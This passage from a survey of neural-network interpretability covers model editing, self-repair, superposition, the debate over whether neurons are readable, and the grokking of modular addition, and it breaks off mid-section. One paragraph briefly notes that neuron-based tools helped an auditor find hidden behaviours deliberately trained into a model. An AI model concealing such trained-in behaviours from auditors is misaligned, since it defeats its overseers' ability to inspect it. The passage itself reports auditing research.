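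This is less strange given that several layers can add to the same answer through the residual stream. Suppose three layers add 1, 6 and 1 toward "Seattle". Tracing will point to the middle one, but an edit that adds 10 toward "Paris" in any of the three will outweigh the total of 8. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can control the answer, not that the fact was stored there before. Hase and colleagues refute the inference from causal tracing results to the best place for an edit, but they do not refute causal tracing as a way to find which activations carry information.

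These results come from small models that were already old by 2026, and later work has changed the conclusions mainly by testing the edits more strictly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods with a reported success rate of about 97 percent succeeded in only 38.5 percent of cases when the model had to answer questions in a realistic way. In many earlier tests, the experimenters had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece while scoring it. The methods tested in the paper also failed drastically after a thousand edits in a row.

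*AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the overlap problem by restricting each change to directions that leave the outputs for a large sample of existing knowledge almost untouched. This allows many more edits before the model deteriorates. Barez and colleagues still include editing by localisation among the field's safety applications in 2026, though they list incompleteness as an open problem. The newer methods make facts easier to change, but they don't overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues, because a better edit isn't evidence of where the original fact was stored.

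### When later layers make up for a missing part

Ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes, can understate what the part does, even though it looks like a more direct test. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. They found three heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. But removing these heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before now did the copying.

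In self-repair, later heads compensate for the removal of an earlier one. If a head contributes 3 units toward the right answer, and removing it causes a later head to contribute 2 more, the score falls by only 1. Someone who looked only at that fall would underestimate the first head by two thirds, and might conclude that the second head does nothing. This is a measurable version of Stich's objection to Clark, that the answer would have been much the same without the part that actually produced it.

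Models can learn to compensate for missing parts even without dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a model trained without it. Removing one attention layer often caused a later one to compensate. The paper also describes late feed-forward layers that normally push down the most likely answer, and that push it down less when an earlier part is missing.

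Some of the repair is simple arithmetic. Transformers divide the stream by its length before they read the answer from it. If the stream is the vector (3, 4), where the second number measures support for the right answer, dividing by the length, 5, gives a support of 0.8. Removing a head that supplies half of the second number changes the vector to (3, 2). Its length falls to about 3.6, so the support is 0.55 rather than the 0.4 it would have been if the length had stayed the same. The division thus offsets part of the loss without any component detecting the damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this effect can restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. It also found that self-repair is common across model families and sizes, but is imperfect and varies a good deal from one input to the next.

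A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing, though a large drop is better evidence that it matters. Researchers can hold all later parts at their original activations and measure only the part's direct contribution, but this puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. They can also remove parts together, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

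### Rules without reading the units

One way to explain a network whose parts are hard to separate is to describe what it does without assigning meanings to the parts. *Extracting Rules from Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) does this by extracting if-then rules with a method called validity interval analysis. The method gives each unit an interval within which its activation may lie. To test a rule, it sets the input intervals to match the "if" part and the output interval to contradict the "then" part. It then narrows the intervals by passing these limits forwards and backwards through the layers. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the "if" part and violate the "then" part, so the rule is proved.

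We can try this on the hand-built network. The rule is "If the animal is a fish and the four units for legs are on, the answer is 'false'." The other four property units may take any value from 0 to 1, so n lies between 4 and 8. The sum for the first hidden unit then lies between −9.5 and −5.5, and the sum for the second between −4.5 and −0.5. Both units must be off, which contradicts the assumption that the output is "true". This one calculation covers "Fish have legs", "Fish have fleas" and every other combination with those four units on, including untested ones.

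A rule that someone has merely observed, such as the one for NETtalk's soft "c", has no such guarantee. However, the method can fail to prove true rules, because it uses a separate interval for each unit and doesn't account for how units vary together. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. The method also requires someone to propose rules worth testing.

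Thrun tried the method on robot-arm networks with continuous inputs and a distributed hidden code, so it doesn't depend on each hidden unit having a clear meaning of its own. But as with soft "c", the rules describe the network's behaviour and may not be the procedure it follows.

### Training networks to have separable parts

The other response is to change the network. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from models whose parts are already separate. An additive model computes

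y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each function depends on one input, so one can read off what each input contributed. Such models do well on small tables of data but can't represent inputs that matter only in combination.

The sixteen propositions are a case of this. Suppose that a model adds a score for the animal to a score for the property and answers "true" above some threshold. Dogs need a higher score than fish because dogs have legs and fish don't, but fish need a higher score than dogs because fish have fins and dogs don't, so no additive model can meet both requirements. Adding a term for each of the 21 combinations of three animals and seven properties would give every fact its own number, which one could inspect or delete. But the term for "Cats have legs" would never be trained, so the model would lose the ability to generalise that made the original network interesting.

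Seet and colleagues propose hardware in which each node can compute more but communicates less with the others, so that a model has to keep its computation local. They support the proposal with analogies and a survey of possible hardware, not with results from a trained language model. The closest evidence they cite is brain-inspired modular training, which penalises long connections between units. It made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small.

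OpenAI has measured both the benefit and the drawback in language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, which in the sparsest models left about one in a thousand. With so few connections, each unit can take part in only some of the network's computations. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task after they replaced the activation of each remaining part with its average. These sets, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

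In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One unit in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The circuit consists of these two units, two channels of the attention head and five channels of the residual stream. It could do the task when the researchers ablated the rest of the model. When they removed the circuit instead, the model failed, which shows that no other part of the model made up for the loss through self-repair.

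They could also predict the model's mistakes from a circuit. The circuit for nested brackets estimates depth by averaging over the preceding text, so they predicted that a long stretch of text would dilute the signal and make the model lose track of the nesting, which it did.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed size, greater sparsity made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but it remained difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-2 XL has. The researchers also report preliminary results from training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate the activations of one into those of the other. A readable circuit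 in the sparse model might then help explain the dense one.

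## The cat-and-car neuron: do networks mix unrelated concepts?

Gao and colleagues obtained readable units by forcing nearly all of a model's weights to zero during training. Ordinary networks have no such constraint. The best-known sign that their units mix unrelated things comes from InceptionV1, a network Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) looked at the photographs that activated each unit most. They also used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible.

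Many units responded to one clear subject, such as curves at a particular angle or dogs' heads facing one way. But one unit in a late layer responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. They rejected the idea that the unit was detecting some feature shared by cats and cars, because the visualisations contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious common element.

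Polysemantic units make it harder to trace a computation. If a path runs through ten units and each could mean any of three things, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to read the path.

*Zoom In* also suggested how the mixing might arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contained a clean car detector, which combined windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. Its strongest connections to the next layer went to several units that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it let the network use fewer units. Photographs of cars seldom contain dogs, so the same units could represent a car when no dog was present, and a later layer could recover the car from the combination of units.

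### Are units better than other directions?

Instead of interpreting individual units, we can interpret directions in a layer's activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) compared the two approaches in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ran the network on images it had not trained on, recorded one layer's activations φ(x) for each image x, and selected the images with the highest values of φ(x)·v for a chosen direction v. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others, these are the images that activate that unit most. If v is random, they are the images whose activations lie furthest along an arbitrary mixture of all the units.

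Szegedy and colleagues tried this on networks for handwritten digits and on a photograph classifier. The images from random directions seemed to have as much in common with each other as the images from single units did. One random direction, for example, picked out dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations and not in the individual units.

They judged the images by eye, without a score, and the test is easy to pass. Similar photographs have similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

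*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. It used 63,305 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, grass and stripes. For each unit, it marked the image regions where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5 percent, and compared these with the regions for each concept:

score = area in both regions / area in either region

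If a unit marks 100 pixels and a lamp covers 60, with 40 pixels in common, they cover 120 pixels in total and the score is 40/120, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues computed this score over the whole image set and counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each would reach it if they shared only 77.

They then randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, as in the rotation of the bird and swimmer units, and repeated the measurement. The rotated layer contained the same information, but about 80 percent fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Units in that network were therefore much easier to match with named concepts than arbitrary directions. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion, at least for concepts that people had thought to label.

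A carefully chosen direction may still be better than a unit. Colin and colleagues started from 80 units of ResNet50, another photograph classifier. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the activations, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that hardly did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. They did better with directions, especially in the deepest layers. The classifier's scores also depended more on the directions than on the units.

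These directions came from the unit's own top images, so we would expect them to cover a narrower range than the unit does. The experiment is good evidence that we can split a mixed unit into clearer parts. But it doesn't show that the parts are unrelated, which is what superposition would imply.

Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) asked whether the readable units are the ones that matter, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They gave each unit a selectivity score

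(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated units in networks for digits, small pictures and photographs. Highly selective units were no more important to the networks' accuracy than unselective ones. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same pictures and compared the five that did best on new pictures with the five that did worst. The worst five lost accuracy faster as units were missing, so the better networks relied less on any single unit.

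A study of only the units that are easy to interpret would thus miss much of what a network uses. But a unit can be easy to interpret without being selective for a class. A unit that responds only to fur, for example, scores low on class selectivity because many of InceptionV1's categories have fur. Self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for a unit that researchers remove, could also hide that unit's importance.

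### How superposition would work

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) shows superposition in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the originals:

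h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The table WᵀW contains the dot products of these directions, so the entry in row i and column j is how much feature j leaks into the reading for feature i. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features with two hidden numbers. When the features were never zero, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without ReLU never represented more than two features,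 however sparse they were.

The pentagon shows how five features can fit into two dimensions and how they then interfere with each other. The five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and the other pairs have cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the readings before the bias are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 brings the two neighbours' readings to 0, and ReLU sets the negative readings to 0.

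| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses features 1 and 3, which are present, and gives a positive reading for feature 2, which is absent. Features 1 and 3 each get a reading of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its reading is still 0.309 after the bias.

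Such a network is useful only if this combination is rare. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that the features are independent. If each is active a tenth of the time, at least two are active together in only about 8 percent of cases. If each is active half the time, that happens in 81 percent of cases. To compare the pentagon with the simpler solution, we can first lengthen its directions by a factor of 1.2 and lower the bias to −0.447, so that a single active feature reads exactly 1. The simpler solution stores two features exactly and always guesses the average for the other three. The average total squared errors are then:

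| How often each feature is active | Two features stored exactly | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| One time in two | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Sparsity therefore decides which arrangement training favours, because sparse features seldom interfere.

Elhage and colleagues found more elaborate shapes in larger versions with equally important features. The features split into small groups that hardly interacted, and each group formed a regular figure, such as an opposite pair, a triangle, a pentagon or a tetrahedron. They measured the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

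Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction with length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, as one would expect for five features in two dimensions. Opposite pairs get a half each. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, there is room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the leaks between any two features can be much smaller than 0.309.

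In the pentagon, each hidden unit responds to several features, so the cat-and-car unit could arise the same way. Features that share a unit don't need to have anything in common, except that they are rarely active together. If real networks do this, we can't infer much about the other features a unit responds to from knowing one of them.

But the toy model shows only that training can produce superposition, not that it did so in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues chose features that were independent of one another and trained the network only to store them. In photographs, whiskers, fur and cat ears tend to appear together, and a classifier has to compute new features from earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues also found polysemantic units in toy models that had a ReLU on the hidden layer and had to compute something, but those features were artificial too.

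### A shared shape instead of superposition

Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit, later changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues that the field misread its main examples and that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts together. By then he worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that, on his new reading, the famous unit responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* had ruled out this sort of shared feature. One could test the new reading by showing the network V shapes with no cat or car, and cat faces altered to remove the V. If the reading is right, only the first set should activate the unit. It would be harder to explain why feature visualisation produced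 whiskers, which a plain V detector would not need.

He makes a different argument about the car circuit. If the network had stored "car" among the dog units, some later unit would have to read that combination to recover it, but he reports that none does. This is a good objection, because storing a feature is pointless if nothing uses it. He also knows of no second published circuit with the right shape, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on how hard people have looked.

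He thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit extends from its first subject to related ones as training goes on. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

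A connection of this kind explains how the unit came to respond to both things, but we still can't tell from the unit's activity which of them is present. Even if a V shape is all that cats and cars share, the network still needs other units to tell them apart. Robinson's eye-movement cells posed the same problem, because a single firing rate could come from several commands.

### Does a smaller network mix more?

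The two accounts lead to different predictions about smaller networks. If superposition happens when a network runs out of units, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each unit. Cammarata instead expects its units to cover broader categories, with one unit for cars in general where a larger network has separate units for many kinds of car.

He retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were readable, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely readable, with broader categories in the smaller ones. He concludes that the old design caused problems in its later layers and that poor tools made those problems look worse.

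This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because the same data and the same number of units gave a readable network once the design changed. A shortage of units therefore can't by itself have made the last layer unreadable. But the new network's readable units don't prove that the original's units were never in superposition. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least readable units during training, and found that their responses spread to neighbouring subjects, not arbitrary ones. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because what counts as neighbouring is a matter of judgement, and anyone who looks long enough can find something that two pictures have in common.

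Colin and colleagues' result is also a reason for some caution about the role of design. ResNet50 came after InceptionV1, and its designers added shortcut connections to help deep layers learn. Yet directions had the largest advantage over units in ResNet50's deepest layers.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron in a current language model can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and each of these two sides is called a pole. In an early audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he and others estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Roughly another 7 percent have two related functions, and the auditors do not yet understand about 2 to 4 percent. A neuron that detects one thing on its positive side and another on its negative side can therefore count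 as two poles with one main function each.

Earlier figures were far lower. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each unit of GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the unit's activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the units were interpretable. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of units in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0.

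The difference between 1.7 and 90 percent does not measure how much more readable models have become. The earlier study tested whether a short text could predict a unit's activations, while the audit tested whether a unit has one main function and used better tools. Cammarata warns that the audit's number depends on what counts as a single thing and whether weak activations are included. For instance, a unit for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 percent of units have no arbitrary mixture, though from small samples.

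*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about other language models. Even the units most closely tied to one concept consistently responded to others, but different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. If a unit usually outputs about 3 for one concept and about 8 for another, its activation can identify the concept even though the unit is polysemantic. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a weak response to a second concept makes a unit polysemantic under one definition but only adds an offshoot under the other.

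### What the companion paper measured

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 10, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its units into groups called experts and uses only some of these groups for each piece of text. The paper measures how many units matter at a time, how many functions a unit has, and how well a description of a unit predicts what it does.

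First, they kept only the strongest activations in the experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, by 2.9 percent. Then they traced which earlier parts of the model drive each unit and which later parts use its output, and grouped the results into modes. A unit has several modes if it plays different roles in different texts. Most units had a single mode, or one with far more effect than the others. One unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

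Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the units and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text 95 percent of the time. Replacing the unit's strong activations with predicted ones repaired some of the damage from removing the unit, reaching 73 percent of the most this method could repair. The agents could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text.

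The last two results are more convincing than the 95 percent figure. Suppose a unit responds only to the *Titanic* and someone describes it as responding to boats. That description is too broad, but it would still separate passages about the *Titanic* from random text, since random text is rarely about boats. It would be much less useful for predicting how strongly the unit responds to each word. Tigges and colleagues also grant that some units are genuinely polysemantic, so their paper is more moderate than the title of Cammarata's essay.

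Other groups have found units more useful than the field had assumed. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Shafran, Geiger and Geva observe in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that such dictionaries often do poorly in tests of whether their entries cause the model's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in a language model's feed-forward layers were as sparse a basis as these dictionaries, and used the units to trace circuits.

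### The same output for two unrelated inputs

A unit can seem to mix unrelated concepts because people have looked only at what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examined what each unit contributes to the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is active in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to output the word "John".

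Each feed-forward unit multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A unit might add two unrelated concepts at once if its vector pointed partly toward each. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also found that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The cat-and-car case might therefore be settled by checking how the later layers of InceptionV1 use the unit. If they use it for the same purpose in both kinds of photograph, such as to support any category with a V-shaped front, the unit only appears to mix unrelated concepts. If they use it to support "tabby" and "sports car" for separate reasons, Olah and colleagues' description still fits. Knowing that cats and cars both contain a V would not be enough to decide.

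Superposition could also occur in the residual stream but not in the units. Linsefors (2026) argues for this combination in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (MLP is another name for the feed-forward layers). One reason is that if every part of the network used overlapping directions, the interference would add up to too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Another is that the stream needs compression more than the units do. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers with 25,600 feed-forward units each, and these roughly 1.6 million units all write to a stream of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions in the stream can be at right angles to one another, so some of the units' directions must overlap unless the units reuse the same few thousand.

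This division fits the toy models fairly well. The pentagon is in a layer with no ReLU on its hidden numbers, which makes that layer more like the stream than the feed-forward units. If the division holds, Cammarata could be right about units, but anyone who reads the stream would still have to deal with overlapping directions, as people who edit stored facts already do.

### How far the result goes

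Cammarata's essay drew much praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, in *MIT Technology Review*, reports three of the responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay makes the public think the field is further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

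Potts's first complaint was fairer in October than it is now, since the companion paper and Shone and Dunlap's study have supplied measurements. The second is harder to answer. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right because they concern different things. One could know the main job of nearly every unit and still be unable to say how the units together produce a particular answer. Nanda's view is consistent with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which he and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced ten months earlier that they were shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models toward solving particular safety problems directly. Readable units make reverse engineering more promising, but it may still not be the best use of researchers' time.

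Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of units matter.

One obstacle is the number of units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how many units each of 23 open models must keep for each piece of text if loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the rise reported in the companion paper. Larger models needed more units, but a smaller share of their total.

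| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Units needed for each piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Explaining one short piece of output from the largest Gemma model would take nearly three million words, at ten words for each unit needed. If 3 percent of those units could not be described, more than 8,000 would remain unexplained. These counts don't contradict the claim that most units are readable, though inneratom-ai has not yet published a test of the 90 percent figure. They show that a model can become sparser in percentage terms while a full explanation of each step grows longer. For the model in the companion paper, inneratom-ai also found that the share of active units kept is about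 18 percent, rather than 7.8 percent, if the count includes an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

An average loss can also hide large effects on rare texts. Loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of text. If the average is 2, a rise of 2.9 percent adds 0.058, which is negligible if spread evenly. But the average would rise just as much if 99 out of 100 pieces of text were unaffected and the loss on the hundredth rose by 5.8, which would make the correct continuation about 330 times less likely. The published average doesn't show whether this happens, which matters because safety research is often about rare cases.

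testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the related question of which texts the descriptions rest on. The reason to look inside a model is partly to anticipate what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on malicious prompts, nonsense, or patterns that the model meets for the first time in the prompt itself. A simple standard would be whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

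Readable units already have some practical uses, none of which requires explaining the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by what activates them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the units worked about as well as using trained methods. The units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model.

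Such an explanation would also have to include the weights between the units. Suppose one unit detects a V shape and another detects fur, each outputs 0 or 1, and a later unit is on when the weighted sum of their outputs, plus a bias, is positive. Even if the first two units are clearly labeled, we can't tell what the later unit computes without knowing its weights and bias.

| Weight from V shape | Weight from fur | Bias | When the later unit is on |
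|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | V shape and fur, as in a cat's face |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | V shape without fur, as in a car's front |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Either one |

With two inputs, anyone can work out the answer from the table. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the units involved represent something related to the fact. We could list those units to see what the model used. But to learn how it reached the answer, we would have to follow many small contributions through the weights, and some of those contributions depend on what other units are doing.

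## Modular addition: a network explained in full

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and then traced its whole computation through its weights. In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches the modulus, much as the hours do on a clock. For example, 85 + 67 = 152, which is 39 modulo 113 because 152 − 113 = 39.

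The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units. It takes in two numbers and an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number has its own symbol instead of being written in digits, so the input doesn't show that 86 comes after 85. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

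### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The network turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

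   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It scores each candidate answer c by

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum.

We can follow 5 + 4 modulo 7 with a single frequency, k = 1. Each step is then 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975), where the first entry is the cosine and the second the sine, and 4 becomes (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

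cosine of the sum: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223

sine of the sum: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

This is the point for 2, and the scores agree:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |

Nothing in this calculation subtracts 7 from 9, because nine steps around the circle end at the same place as two.

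With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The trained network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

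To add 85 and 67 modulo 113, a person adds 5 and 7, carries the 1, gets 152 and subtracts 113. The network's intermediate results also have exact formulas, but they are different from a person's, so someone who searched the network for a carried digit would find nothing. Unlike Robinson with his eye-movement cells, Nanda and colleagues had no list of signals to look for, but they noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, then showed which frequencies the network used. This worked because modular addition is cyclic, but nobody knows of a similar mathematical tool for English spelling.

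### How complete is the explanation?

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the weights that turn each number into a vector, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights from the feed-forward units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency and their products explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation.

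Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas in place of the 433 units' activations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions kept | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A weighted sum of five cosines in place of the scores | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

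The fourth row is the most convincing evidence. The five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and using them alone gave better results than using the full scores. The remaining 5 percent is probably error, then, rather than another method the network relies on. The last row rules out self-repair, because the damaged network did worse than guessing.

The explanation is not quite complete. The formulas fit 79 of the units less well. They also describe what the units compute, but don't show from the weights how ReLU approximates a product.

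The explanation's main use was to show what happened during training. It isn't needed to check the network's accuracy, because a computer can run all 12,769 sums. The network soon memorised its training sums, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose sharply, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies and again without them. They found that the circular method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on other sums improved. The sharp rise came when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

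Barez and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking. They also report that a later account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, correctly predicted new effects. However, the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have used them to predict the rise.

### The clock and the pizza

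Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks modulo 59 and found that some use a different algorithm, which they call the pizza. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the clock.

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points, where a clock network multiplies their coordinates. Modulo 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 2:

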